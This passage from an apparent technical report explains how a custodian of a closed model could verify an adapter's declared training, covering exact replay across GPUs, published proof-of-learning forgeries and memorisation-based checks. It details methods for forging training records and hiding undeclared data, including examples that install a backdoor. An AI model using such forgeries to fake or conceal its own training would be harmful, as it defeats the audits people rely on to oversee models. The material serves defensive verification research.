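Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted numbers. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with smaller formats, in which they add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. With 32-bit arithmetic, two orders of addition give totals that differ only in the last bit. But the true total is very close to the midpoint between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so rounding to 16 bits gives 23.375 for one order and about 23.391 for the other, a difference thousands of times larger than before rounding.

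The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded the values near a midpoint. If the auditor's GPU rounds one of these values the other way, the auditor copies the trainer's choice. This made training identical across every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, for both ResNet-50 and GPT-2. Compared with running without the method, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 values per step.

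But nobody knows in advance which values those will be, so the log is large. For GPT-2 it took about 20 megabytes per step after compression, or 60 gigabytes for a run of 3,000 steps. Its size depends on how many numbers the layers output, not on how many weights the run trains, so using LoRA would save little. A model with billions of weights would presumably need a far larger log. Srivastava and colleagues leave training on several machines to future work. Their method also requires training at a higher precision than that of the final weights, which is slow on most hardware.

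Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) also object in *Verde* that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will stay within the extra digits. Because the auditor follows the trainer's log, a dishonest trainer has a little control over the final weights.

### Fixing the order of every addition

Arun and colleagues instead rewrote the operations. Their library, RepOps, makes every supported GPU do the additions that affect each result in the same order. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum of products, so RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once, in any order, but adds the products within each entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and cosines, because different hardware may otherwise compute them slightly differently.

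LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama model took 126% longer with RepOps than with standard PyTorch on an A100 GPU. This seems to be the closest published test to a custodian's case, but it probably understates the overhead because both versions used 32-bit numbers. Most LoRA runs use 16-bit numbers, for which GPUs have much faster circuits. The overhead ranged from 67% for training a smaller Llama model on an A100 to 374% for the same model on an older T4. This version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU.

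Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended the method to a cluster in 2026. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, from scratch on 48 GPUs in six machines over about a month. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits.

Repeating the run exactly also required controlling several things outside the individual operations. The training data was one fixed sequence that didn't depend on the number of GPUs, and each random number was computed directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The GPUs combined their gradients in a fixed pattern, so an auditor with one device can compute each GPU's share in turn and add the gradients in the same pattern.

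Making training reproducible slowed it considerably. On six machines, training ran 5.2 times slower than an optimised PyTorch version, even though Open-1B used 8-bit arithmetic to save time. With 16-bit arithmetic, the reproducible version ran 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every step, and they say that the final one proves that the model was trained as declared. That claim seems too strong until people have replayed the steps. Replaying them all on one machine isn't feasible, so the team hopes that many independent auditors will each check a few. An adapter run is small enough that a custodian might replay every step itself.

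### Narrowing a disagreement to one operation

Exact repetition also lets two parties who disagree about a run find where their computations diverged. In *Verde*, a client gives the same training job to two or more companies. If their final hashes differ, a referee with little computing power decides who is right. The method guarantees the correct result if at least one company is honest, but the referee will accept a wrong one if all of them are dishonest.

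For example, in a run of 3,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, the referee might compare the two companies' checkpoint hashes and find that they match up to step 1,600 and differ at step 1,700. Both companies rerun those 100 steps and save a hash after each one, which shows that their hashes first differ at, say, step 1,643. They then list every operation in that step, from the forward pass to the optimizer update, with hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first operation where the lists differ.

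If the lists contain different operations, one company didn't run the agreed model, and the referee can see which. If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the training data, the last checkpoint or an earlier operation. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation, which is the only computation it has to do. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoint hashes per round, the companies repeat less than 6% of the training.

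A custodian with the base model and enough GPUs doesn't need a referee to decide whether a replay matches, but the same search could help it understand a mismatch. If the batches differ, the data declaration is probably wrong. If a matrix multiplication gives different outputs from identical inputs, the cause is more likely a difference in software or hardware.

### What the custodian gains by controlling both runs

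When a researcher trains inside the enclave, the custodian can replay her run on the same type and number of GPUs, using a saved copy of the same software and deterministic settings for both runs. Because the results don't have to match across different hardware, the custodian can avoid the rounding logs and most of the computing overhead of RepOps. A partner's data centre with different GPUs would need one of those methods, or a tolerance for small differences in the results.

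When the replay is exact, the custodian can compare hashes instead of choosing a tolerance. This leaves no gap between the recorded and replayed weights that a forger could exploit or that could carry hidden information. The researcher can save a hash after every step. At 32 bytes each, 3,000 hashes take 96 kilobytes, and Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimizer state of a 66-million-weight model in under a second. If the custodian replays the whole run, it doesn't need the intermediate checkpoints.

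Comparing hashes doesn't show how much two results differ, so a mismatch looks the same whether the researcher used a different dataset or the custodian updated a library. Keeping the checkpoints therefore still makes sense, because after a mismatch the custodian can measure the reproduction error and look for the cause before accusing anyone.

The custodian should also test its own set-up before the project starts by training a small adapter twice and comparing the hashes. If they differ, it can then look for the kernel responsible.

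### What breaks exact replay

Software updates are probably the most common problem, because a new driver or library can select a different kernel for the same operation. According to *Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026), two computers that apply the same gradients to a LoRA adapter need matching numerical execution, optimizer code and precision of the optimizer's stored state to keep their copies identical. Those computers receive the gradients, but a custodian has to recompute them from the data, so everything in the base model's forward and backward passes has to match too.

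The way the custodian divides a batch can also affect the result. If the researcher ran all 16 dialogues together but the custodian's GPU can hold only four at a time, the custodian has to add up four partial gradients, and the result may differ in the last digits. The training record should therefore include how each batch was divided. Changing the type of processor usually rules out an exact match unless the software was written to give identical results on both types. For example, *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes replaying parts of a GPU run on an ordinary processor inside an enclave, and the comparison still needs a floating-point tolerance.

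Many adapter runs fit on one machine, but a large closed model may need several GPUs just to hold its weights. If such a run stops after a hardware failure and resumes on fewer GPUs, it will add its partial results in a different order, and ordinary data loaders may also serve the examples in a different order. Open-1B's fixed pattern prevents this, but combining gradients across six machines with it took 3.5 times as long as with NVIDIA's standard software.

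Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than training on a fixed dataset, because the model generates its own training data. It writes answers, a scoring program or another model rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. A rounding difference can change one sampled word, which changes the rest of the answer. The two runs are then training on different text, so the gap between them can grow sharply within a single step.

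Part of the solution is to make sampling exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that split each sum the same way regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and extended the method to reinforcement learning. Another difficulty is that training systems often use one program to write the answers and another to compute the gradients, and the two may assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that make the two programs agree bit for bit, even when they spread the model over different numbers of GPUs.

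A researcher could instead save every answer the model wrote, with its score, so that the custodian can replay the training as if on a fixed dataset. That would check the weight updates but not whether the model wrote those answers. To check that too, the custodian would have to regenerate some of them with the version of the adapter that was used to write them, which isn't always the latest one. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the machines that wrote the answers could be one update behind the machine that did the training.

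## How have forged training records passed the checks?

A forger has very few ways to cheat if the custodian repeats the whole run and gets identical weights. The original proof-of-learning protocol is easier to cheat because the verifier replays only some segments and accepts small differences. Researchers soon forged records that exploited both allowances, and others in which every checkpoint was genuine and only the data were false.

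### Examples altered to produce almost no gradient

Zhang, Liu and colleagues forged records for image classifiers in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the same year Jia and colleagues published the method. The forger has stolen a finished model and needs a believable path to it from random weights. He has the training images and can alter them. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues used a similar technique to control the gradient that an image produces.

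In their first attempt, the forger trains a fresh model honestly for a while, then alters a single batch so that one training step covers the large remaining distance to the stolen weights. On CIFAR-10, this took about as much computing time as honest training, and the reproduction error was still 0.28, against 0.03 for an honest record, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, couldn't get this to work either, and point out that one CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the gradient of the ResNet-20 classifier has about 270,000. That comparison is a little unfair, since a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 values. But pixels can take only 256 levels, and having enough values to adjust doesn't guarantee that some setting of them gives the desired gradient.

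In the version that worked, the data has to meet a much weaker requirement. The forger spaces the invented checkpoints so closely that neighbouring ones differ by less than the tolerance, and alters the images until they produce almost no gradient. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely move from the starting checkpoint, so they are still within the tolerance of the next one and the segment passes. The check measures only how far the replayed weights end up from the recorded ones, so it can't distinguish a replay that followed the recorded path from one that hardly moved.

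Shrinking an image's gradient is fairly easy, because it mostly means making the image fit its label better. In the CIFAR-10 test, the alterations cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12. The forger's starting weights also had to pass the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so Zhang and colleagues drew random weights and rearranged them to bring them closer to the stolen model. The test can't detect this because it ignores the order of the weights.

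Each forged step took ten rounds of alteration, at three gradient computations per round, plus one computation for the step itself, which makes 31. Honest training took 78,000 gradient computations. Forging was therefore cheaper as long as the forged record had fewer than

78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps

Based on measured running time, the upper limit was higher, at about 4,000 steps. The lower limit was about 1,000 steps, below which the forged record did worse than an honest one on at least one of the four distance measures tested. On CIFAR-100, a harder image set with 100 classes, the workable range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps. Altering all the batches of a segment together widened the ranges to 1,000–6,000 steps for CIFAR-10 and 1,500–4,000 for CIFAR-100.

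Zhang and colleagues concede that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can easily defeat the attack by checking that nobody has changed it, but they consider it realistic that the verifier doesn't know it. In their example, two hospitals share data, one later claims the other's model, and an outsider has to settle the dispute. Comparing the two sides' datasets may not help the outsider, because the forgery also worked when the forger used a half of CIFAR-10 that the model's real owner hadn't trained on, which left no original images to compare with the altered ones.

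### Who sets the checkpoint interval

Fang and colleagues, who include all seven of the original protocol's authors, agree that the protocol can be broken but say that this attack works only against weak settings. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint interval of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, so the replayed weights could be off by a tenth of the distance between independent models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both tenfold, the alterations failed. Training software adds small values in certain layers for numerical stability, and these keep the gradient slightly above zero even when the model's answer is perfect. Fang and colleagues argue that the verifier should set the interval and can block the attack by choosing a short one.

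The interval of 100 steps between checkpoints was stricter than the original suggestion of one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. A verifier who followed that suggestion would have been more vulnerable to forged records.

The two groups also disagree about how much computation forgery takes. Fang and colleagues timed the published attack code and put each round of alteration at about 43 forward passes (runs of the model without computing gradients). An honest training step takes the equivalent of about three. With ten rounds per forged step, each forged step would take as much computation as 140 honest ones, and forging would stop saving computation at about 540 steps, which is too few for the forgery to pass. Zhang and colleagues' own timings contradict this. The disagreement matters in a dispute about who paid for the training, but much less to a custodian.

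### A fixed tolerance lets small steps through

Fang and colleagues then showed that the forger doesn't need to alter any examples. If the record declares a learning rate close to zero, replaying a segment barely changes the weights, even on random data. The forger can therefore skip training and invent checkpoints that move in small steps from a random start to the stolen model. Producing each checkpoint takes less computation than a forward pass. These records passed on both CIFAR datasets with a tolerance of 0.008, even though the verifier replayed every segment.

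In the earlier four-weight example, the tolerance was 0.01, and the weights moved 0.1 over the honest segment. Suppose a forger's checkpoints are 0.004 apart and replay moves the weights by 0.0001. The replayed weights are then at most 0.0041 from the recorded checkpoint. This is within the tolerance, so the segment passes, even though replaying the declared training produces almost none of the recorded movement.

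The number of segments limits how far a forger can get in this way. An accepted segment can cover at most the tolerance δ plus the distance m that the replay moves, so over n segments

distance from first to last checkpoint ≤ n · (δ + m)

With 30 segments, a tolerance of 0.01 and almost no movement in the replay, a forger can cover a distance of at most about 0.3, which is too short to reach a finished adapter 1.0 away from its starting values. A run of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 has 780 segments. At a tolerance of 0.008, that is enough to cover six times the distance between independent models. A custodian that asks for more frequent checkpoints should therefore also lower the tolerance.

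Fang and colleagues propose making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. A segment passes only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the recorded movement of the weights over the segment, g′ is the movement that replay produces, the double bars denote length, and α is a constant that the verifier chooses. With α = 1, the forged segment above could have an error of at most 0.0001, but its actual error is at least 0.0039, so it fails. The rule also limits differences in direction. With α = 1, the error has to be the shortest side of a triangle whose other two sides are g and g′, so the angle between the two movements is less than 60 degrees.

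In their tests, α = 1 caught both the near-zero learning rate and the altered images, and honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual still passed in all five runs. But α = 1 is too loose for a custodian. If the researcher declares 60% of the learning rate she actually used, replay moves the weights by roughly 0.06, while the record shows a movement of 0.1. The error of 0.04 is below the permitted 0.06, so the false declaration passes. Honest replay in the same example had an error of 0.5% of the movement, so the custodian could set α to 0.05 and still allow ten times that error. Choi and colleagues' measure, which divides the error by the average of the two movements, also catches the false declaration.

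A strict proportional tolerance could lead the custodian to reject an honest record because of the last steps of the run. The learning rate often falls almost to zero there, so rounding differences may be a noticeable share of the small weight changes that remain. The custodian could avoid this by checking the last few segments as one.

### The forger can decide what gets checked

The original verifier replays the Q largest updates in each epoch. A forger can therefore hide false updates by including Q genuine ones that are larger. Fang and colleagues tested this with Q = 5. Their forger did real training for five large updates per epoch and invented the rest, and the verifier picked the five genuine ones every time. The forger needs to do only about as much training as the verifier replays.

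They define a better selection as a representative subset of updates, one that includes at least one false update whenever the record contains any. The largest updates don't meet this definition because the custodian can't tell from their size whether the others are valid. The complete record always qualifies, but nobody knows how to find a smaller subset that does. Drawing segments at random after the researcher commits to her record prevents her from steering the choice, but the custodian may well miss a single false segment.

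### Why nobody can prove that the check is sound

Fang and colleagues conclude that it isn't currently possible to formally prove proof-of-learning robust. They prove that an ideal tolerance exists, the smallest that still accepts a chosen share of honest steps. But a verifier could find it only by knowing how hardware noise is distributed at every point in training, and nobody has a good enough model of that.

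Even with an ideal tolerance, someone who knows the final weights might find a different, valid path to them using less computation than training required. Whether this is possible depends on unsolved questions about gradient descent on loss surfaces with many local minima. Fang and colleagues tried several methods, and all failed. Starting from a different random initialization, they tested every image in the training set and found none that gave an update moving the weights closer to the stolen model. Reordering the data was therefore unlikely to help. When they generated new data instead, reducing the training loss often increased the distance to the stolen weights. They treat these failures as evidence against such an attack but acknowledge that a better method may exist.

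A custodian that can replay the whole run exactly avoids much of this uncertainty, because it needs neither a tolerance nor a representative subset. However, it still has to account for the possibility that different data lead to the same weights.

### True checkpoints, false data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of forgery in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete her data. The company could leave the model unchanged and rewrite the record, replacing each batch that contained her data with another batch that gives nearly the same update. The idea builds on work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that selecting which examples go into a batch can make a training step approximate a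 chosen gradient.

These substitutions work because the gradient of a batch is an average over its examples. In a batch of 100, each example has a small influence, and several others in the dataset may push the weights in a similar direction. The forger can reuse the real checkpoints, so the starting weights, the settings and the size of every update look normal.

In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used the method against membership inference, a family of statistical tests for whether a model was trained on a particular example. If a test indicates that an example was used, the model's owner produces a forged record that omits it. They report valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% in CIFAR-10. Reusing replacement batches for many examples cut the computation more than a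 thousandfold.

These forgeries were judged by whether the resulting model was close to the original and whether membership tests gave the same answers for both. Neither measure shows whether a verifier would notice the substitution during replay.

The method fails for outliers. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a very simple classifier, trained on one example at a time. If all the other examples lie in a limited set of directions (a subspace) and the disputed one lies outside it, no substitute can reproduce its gradient. A confidential document that resembles nothing else in the dataset would therefore probably be hard to hide, which is partly reassuring for a custodian. But one patient's record among thousands of similar ones would be much easier to hide, and a privacy reviewer would care about it just as much.

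### How exact are the substitutes?

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of forged batches with those of honest replay. The researchers trained four models with 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, including a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that classified film reviews. They saved a checkpoint at every step and replayed each record ten times.

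With 32-bit numbers, honest replay on the same type of GPU was off by no more than about 0.000001. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest one, so a verifier with a sensible tolerance would catch it easily. The gap was smaller with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Honest errors rose to as much as 0.0006, and replacing a whole batch gave errors about 100 times larger. When the forger replaced only one example in a batch of 100, the error was one to ten times the honest error, which could fall within a tolerance set with an ordinary safety margin.

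Forging was also harder early in training, when an example's gradient is larger and a good substitute is harder to find. Once the model fits the example well, the gradient is small and the forger can swap the example almost unnoticed. But an example normally appears once in every epoch, so the forger has to replace the early appearances too.

Baluta and colleagues argue that the verifier should accept no error, because the same software, seeds and hardware ought to give identical results. Suliman and colleagues did get zero error with deterministic settings on the same type of GPU, but they consider zero tolerance unrealistic when the original hardware isn't available. A verifier that calibrated its tolerance on its own GPU could reject an honest record from another type, where they saw errors up to 100 times larger. A custodian that owns the enclave can usually provide the matching software,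 seeds and hardware that Baluta and colleagues' argument requires.

Zero tolerance still leaves what *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for verifying unlearning, calls exact forgery, where the substitute batch has precisely the same gradient. Its definition doesn't require the two batches to be the same size, so a custodian should fix the batch size to remove one freedom. Suliman and colleagues prove that exact forgery is impossible for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, if the batch contains one example with an ordinary class label. For larger batches, they prove that infinitely many substitutes exist whenever

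d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

where d is the number of input values per example, b is the batch size and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. A batch of 32 MNIST images in a network with 8 hidden units satisfies this easily, with 25,088 on the left and 6,528 on the right. But the proof allows inputs to take any value, and nothing guarantees that the substitutes are valid images with pixel values between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding valid ones may be computationally infeasible.

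Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, ask how much of the space of possible data could serve as a substitute. For a permitted gradient error ε and examples with d values each, they show that under certain smoothness conditions the share shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model. In linear regression r is 2, so with 100 input values, cutting the permitted error by half shrinks this bound by a factor of 2⁴⁹. Random sampling will practically never find such a substitute. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can construct one deliberately, but expect it to look unlike real data, so that a statistical test on the declared batches could expose it. Kong and colleagues' substitutes were ordinary images from the same dataset and would pass a test of that kind, but their gradients don't match exactly. Exact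 replay and a review of the data therefore catch different forgeries, and a custodian should want both.

### Which forgeries would work for an adapter?

None of these experiments used LoRA, and their largest text model was the film-review transformer, with about 658,000 weights. Applying the results to adapters is therefore an inference.

Unlike a model thief, a researcher who requests an export has a genuine run and all its checkpoints. She needs to invent a training path only if training didn't produce the file, for example because she wrote base weights into it. To hide what she trained on, she would more naturally swap the declared data. The following table shows which precautions would stop each forgery.

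| | Dataset fixed before access | Learning rate from an approved list | Tolerance proportional to movement | Exact replay of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered examples with closely spaced checkpoints | Stops it | Little effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| Near-zero learning rate | No effect | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Large genuine updates that draw the checks | No effect | Makes it harder | No effect | Stops it |
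| Substituted batches | Stops it only if the data order is fixed too | No effect | Helps only if very strict | Stops it unless the gradients match exactly |

The custodian has to lock the dataset before the researcher can use the base model. Otherwise, someone with interactive access could train an undeclared adapter, tailor a dataset to it, and only then commit to the data and start the declared run. Text offers only weak protection against altered examples. Nobody can change a word by an invisibly small amount, as they can a pixel, but text that the model already predicts well produces a small gradient without any alteration.

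The custodian's checks on the starting values of A and B also prevent the researcher from rearranging them as Zhang and colleagues did.

Replaying the whole run from the base model is a stronger check than replaying every segment separately. The verifier starts each separate segment from a checkpoint the researcher supplied, so she can invent checkpoints that approach the final file in small steps. A full replay doesn't load those checkpoints. If she declared a learning rate close to zero, the full replay would end almost where it began, far from the adapter she wants to export.

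Substituted batches are the most serious threat to a custodian that relies on a tolerance. LoRA runs often use bfloat16, the format in which the forgeries' errors came closest to those of honest runs. Checkpoints 100 steps apart also require a larger tolerance than Suliman and colleagues needed for single steps. But adapter runs tend to use small batches. One dialogue in a batch of 16 contributes about 6% of the gradient, compared with 1% in a batch of 100, so swapping it should leave a larger error. Fixing the dataset isn't enough, because the researcher could train on forbidden text and then declare batches from the approved set that give similar gradients.

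### Do fewer trainable weights help the forger?

An adapter has few weights only in comparison with its base model. The researcher's 100-megabyte file holds about 25 million numbers at four bytes each, roughly 90 times as many as ResNet-20. To force an arbitrary update in a single step, she would have to find a batch of text that gives the right value for all of them. Suppose that her 16 dialogues have 500 tokens each (tokens are words or pieces of words) and that the model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. The batch can then carry at most

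16 · 500 · log₂(100,000) ≈ 133,000 bits

of information, or about 0.005 bits per weight. Almost every possible update is therefore out of reach, whatever text she writes.

The same count is less reassuring for a very small adapter. A rank-1 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 weights, so the batch could carry 16 bits for each weight. The count therefore doesn't rule out steering this adapter with one batch, although suitable text may not exist or may be impossible to find. It also doesn't rule out steering the larger adapter over a whole run, because 16,000 different dialogues can carry about 5 bits for each of its weights. Readable text carries far less than these maximum figures, so a researcher who came close to them would probably have to submit gibberish.

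Finding a substitute for a real batch is easier than forcing an arbitrary update, because at least one batch, the real one, is known to produce the required gradient. Small adapters probably make this forgery easier, since they have fewer trainable weights and the substitute's gradient therefore has fewer values to match. A custodian could measure how much easier by searching for substitutes in a few of its own test runs and comparing their errors with those of honest replay.

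Suliman and colleagues' method for exact substitutes doesn't seem to work for adapters, even small ones. Their condition compares the d · b input values the forger can adjust with the values that must stay unchanged, which are d₁ · b outputs of the first layer and d₁ · d entries of its gradient. An adapter has far fewer gradient entries, but the examples still pass through the frozen base layer, so that layer's outputs must stay unchanged too. If the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs, as is common in language models, the outputs alone impose at least as many constraints as there are values to adjust.

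A researcher may also not need to forge a record. She could train one adapter on forbidden data, use it to generate thousands of harmless-looking dialogues, and train a second adapter on those. Some of what the first adapter learned may carry over to the second. The second run's record would be accurate and pass an exact replay, so only someone who asked where the dialogues came from could discover the first run.

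## Which added checks catch forged records?

Even an exact replay of the whole run does not show whether other data could have produced the same adapter, and a custodian that only spot-checks may miss invented checkpoints. Choi and colleagues proposed remedies for both problems, and other researchers have since tried to test a training declaration without any replay.

### What proof-of-training-data requires

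In a proof-of-training-data protocol, the verifier should almost always accept an honest record and almost always reject one with a false dataset, even if the forger spends far more on computation than honest training would take. Choi and colleagues divide this into two conditions:

- Uniqueness: the prover can't find a second dataset that would lead, through honest training and a valid series of checkpoints, to the same final weights.
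- Faithfulness: if the prover submits checkpoints that training on the declared data couldn't have produced, the verifier can detect it.

The forger who invents closely spaced checkpoints violates faithfulness, and the researcher who tailors a dataset to a finished adapter violates uniqueness. An exact replay from the base model is enough to check faithfulness but not uniqueness, so some of the checks below are useful even to a custodian that can run one.

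Choi and colleagues don't prove that their protocol meets either condition, and they call it an opening proposal. They also concede that any check using much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples, so they aim to catch records that misstate a substantial share of the data.

### Deriving the seed from the data

Someone who tailors data to known weights has to choose the data last. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from the dataset itself:

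s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r )

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Public random number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the data order. The last examples in that order form a held-out set.

The researcher would hash each of her 16,000 dialogues, join the hashes, add r and hash the result to get the seed s. The seed might put dialogue 7,112 first, followed by 204 and 15,980. If she then corrects a typo in one dialogue, its hash changes completely. This changes s, so the generator produces an unrelated order. With ten segments per epoch, only about a tenth of the dialogues would stay in the same segment, by chance. The new seed also gives a new A matrix.

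This makes it much harder to substitute batches. Suppose the researcher trained on a dataset with forbidden dialogues and wants to declare a clean one. The clean dataset has its own seed, which determines a starting A and an order that don't match her checkpoints, even for the dialogues that both datasets contain. She can't look for batches with similar gradients, because the seed also determines which dialogues go into each batch. The custodian can recompute the seed from the hashes alone, so it can check the declared order before it sees any data.

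The number r lets an honest researcher repeat an experiment with a different seed. A dishonest researcher could try some of its 4.3 billion values to get a particular order, but 16,000 dialogues have so many possible orders that she would have practically no chance of finding it. The custodian could also choose r after receiving the hashes, so that the researcher could not try different values at all.

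The seed stops a forger from fitting examples to particular weights, but she could still write examples that push the model in the same direction whatever its weights are. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to write such examples. It may be easier with adapters, because every run starts from the same base model and usually stays fairly close to it, so the forger could study beforehand how the model responds to her examples. For example, dialogues generated with a forbidden adapter would probably pass on some of that adapter's behaviour, whatever order they were used in.

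The data also have to exist before training starts. A researcher who adds data in stages can compute a new seed for each stage, as long as each addition is too large for her to try every ordering. In reinforcement learning there is nothing to hash in advance, so the seed can't guarantee uniqueness.

### Testing whether a checkpoint fits its data

To detect invented checkpoints without replaying them, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model fits text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. They measure this memorisation as

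M(d, W) = average loss on the held-out set − loss on d

where d is a training example and W is a checkpoint. A positive value means that the model predicts d better than held-out text. The change in M from one checkpoint to the next shows whether the model learned d during that segment:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a dialogue's loss falls from 2.02 before its segment to 1.90 after it, while the average held-out loss falls from 2.00 to 1.98. M rises from −0.02 to 0.08, so ΔM is 0.10. Comparing with the held-out loss corrects for the model's general improvement, which would have lowered the dialogue's loss a little anyway.

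The verifier can't check the declared order from a single dialogue, because some dialogues are easier than others. It therefore samples dialogues from the declared segment and counts how many have a larger ΔM than the median for training examples from the whole run. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed the median. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2%. The test can only identify which segment an example belongs to, not its exact position, so the prover has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

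A similar count limits how much of the declared data the prover could have left out. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that only the lowest 10% of held-out examples fall below. Few examples from a genuine segment should fall below it, but examples that the prover secretly skipped behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them will. If 3% of the declared examples fall below the line, then at most about

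3% / 10% = 30%

of the segment is missing. This is an upper limit, and the true share could be zero, so Choi and colleagues use a high value as a reason to replay the segment.

They tested all this by training GPT-2 (124 million weights) for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then declined gradually. The pattern disappeared when they assumed a false data order. Three published Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, also showed the pattern, and it was clearer in the larger ones. A 1% sample of the data was usually enough to see it.

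### Results on forged runs

Choi and colleagues then forged records in four ways.

When two GPT-2 runs were spliced together after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped at the splice, as Jia and colleagues had found with image classifiers. The memorisation test also revealed the splice, without replaying any training. A model normally keeps some of its extra fit to earlier segments of its training data, but here that extra fit vanished abruptly at the splice.

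A forger can avoid the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints that are weighted averages of the checkpoints on either side of it. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest this way. They could choose the weightings so that the held-out loss fell as smoothly as in a real run. The invented checkpoints still failed the memorisation test, because none of them fitted its own segment's data especially well. A forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the declared data to fix this, but Choi and colleagues expect the extra movement of the weights to be noticeable.

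Omitted data was also detectable. The estimated upper limit consistently separated complete segments from those missing 5%, 50% or 95% of their data. The estimate was too loose to be useful for the smallest Pythia model but worked for the two larger ones.

The memorisation test can't detect added data, since the verifier doesn't know which undeclared examples to test. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% more data in the form of GitHub code to one GPT-2 segment, and the test results didn't change. But the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, which would lead a verifier to replay that segment, and the replay exposed the addition. If a forger adds data to every segment, no segment stands out, but replaying a few random ones should reveal it. A modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. The forger could leave out some declared examples to make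 room for the secret ones and keep the weight changes normal, but then the test for omitted data applies.

The new tests cost about 1.3% of the original training. For each segment, the verifier computes the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the segment's data, and computing a loss takes about a third as long as a training step:

4 · 1% / 3 ≈ 1.3%

This excludes replay, the only one of these checks that confirmed added data. Hiding added data is probably the most important forgery for a custodian, because a researcher who wants to hide forbidden text has no reason to skip the permitted text. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't detect small additions, such as a few copyrighted documents or the examples that install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). It also can't detect small direct changes to the weights, and they suspect that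 a forger could hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than she reports. An exact replay of the whole run would catch all of these, including the addition of a single dialogue.

### Would the tests work on an adapter?

The experiments used full training runs on billions of tokens, not LoRA. Choi and colleagues say the tests may need adjusting for models trained on less data over many epochs, as most adapters are.

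The researcher's segment has far less data than a GPT-2 segment. A 1% sample of one GPT-2 segment contained about 4.9 million tokens. The researcher's whole segment has 1,600 dialogues, or about 800,000 tokens at 500 each, and 1% of it is only 16 dialogues. If the custodian samples 100 dialogues instead, the compute needed rises to about 8% of training. In practice it would be closer to 12%, because a LoRA step skips the gradients of the frozen weights and so takes less compute than a full training step.

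Training for several epochs also weakens the signal. In the first epoch, the model hasn't seen a dialogue until it reaches that dialogue's segment. By the second, it has already trained once on that dialogue and on all the dialogues in the comparison group, so it has less left to gain. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for two epochs, with the data in a different order each time, and the pattern persisted. That is encouraging, but each epoch of that run contained far more text than an adapter usually sees.

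A falling learning rate may be a bigger obstacle. Memorisation was weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate had fallen. For the smallest Pythia model, just-seen and held-out examples became hard to tell apart, though the 1-billion-weight model still showed a clear difference. In an adapter run, the test will therefore probably be weakest on the last few segments, which lead up to the file the researcher wants to export.

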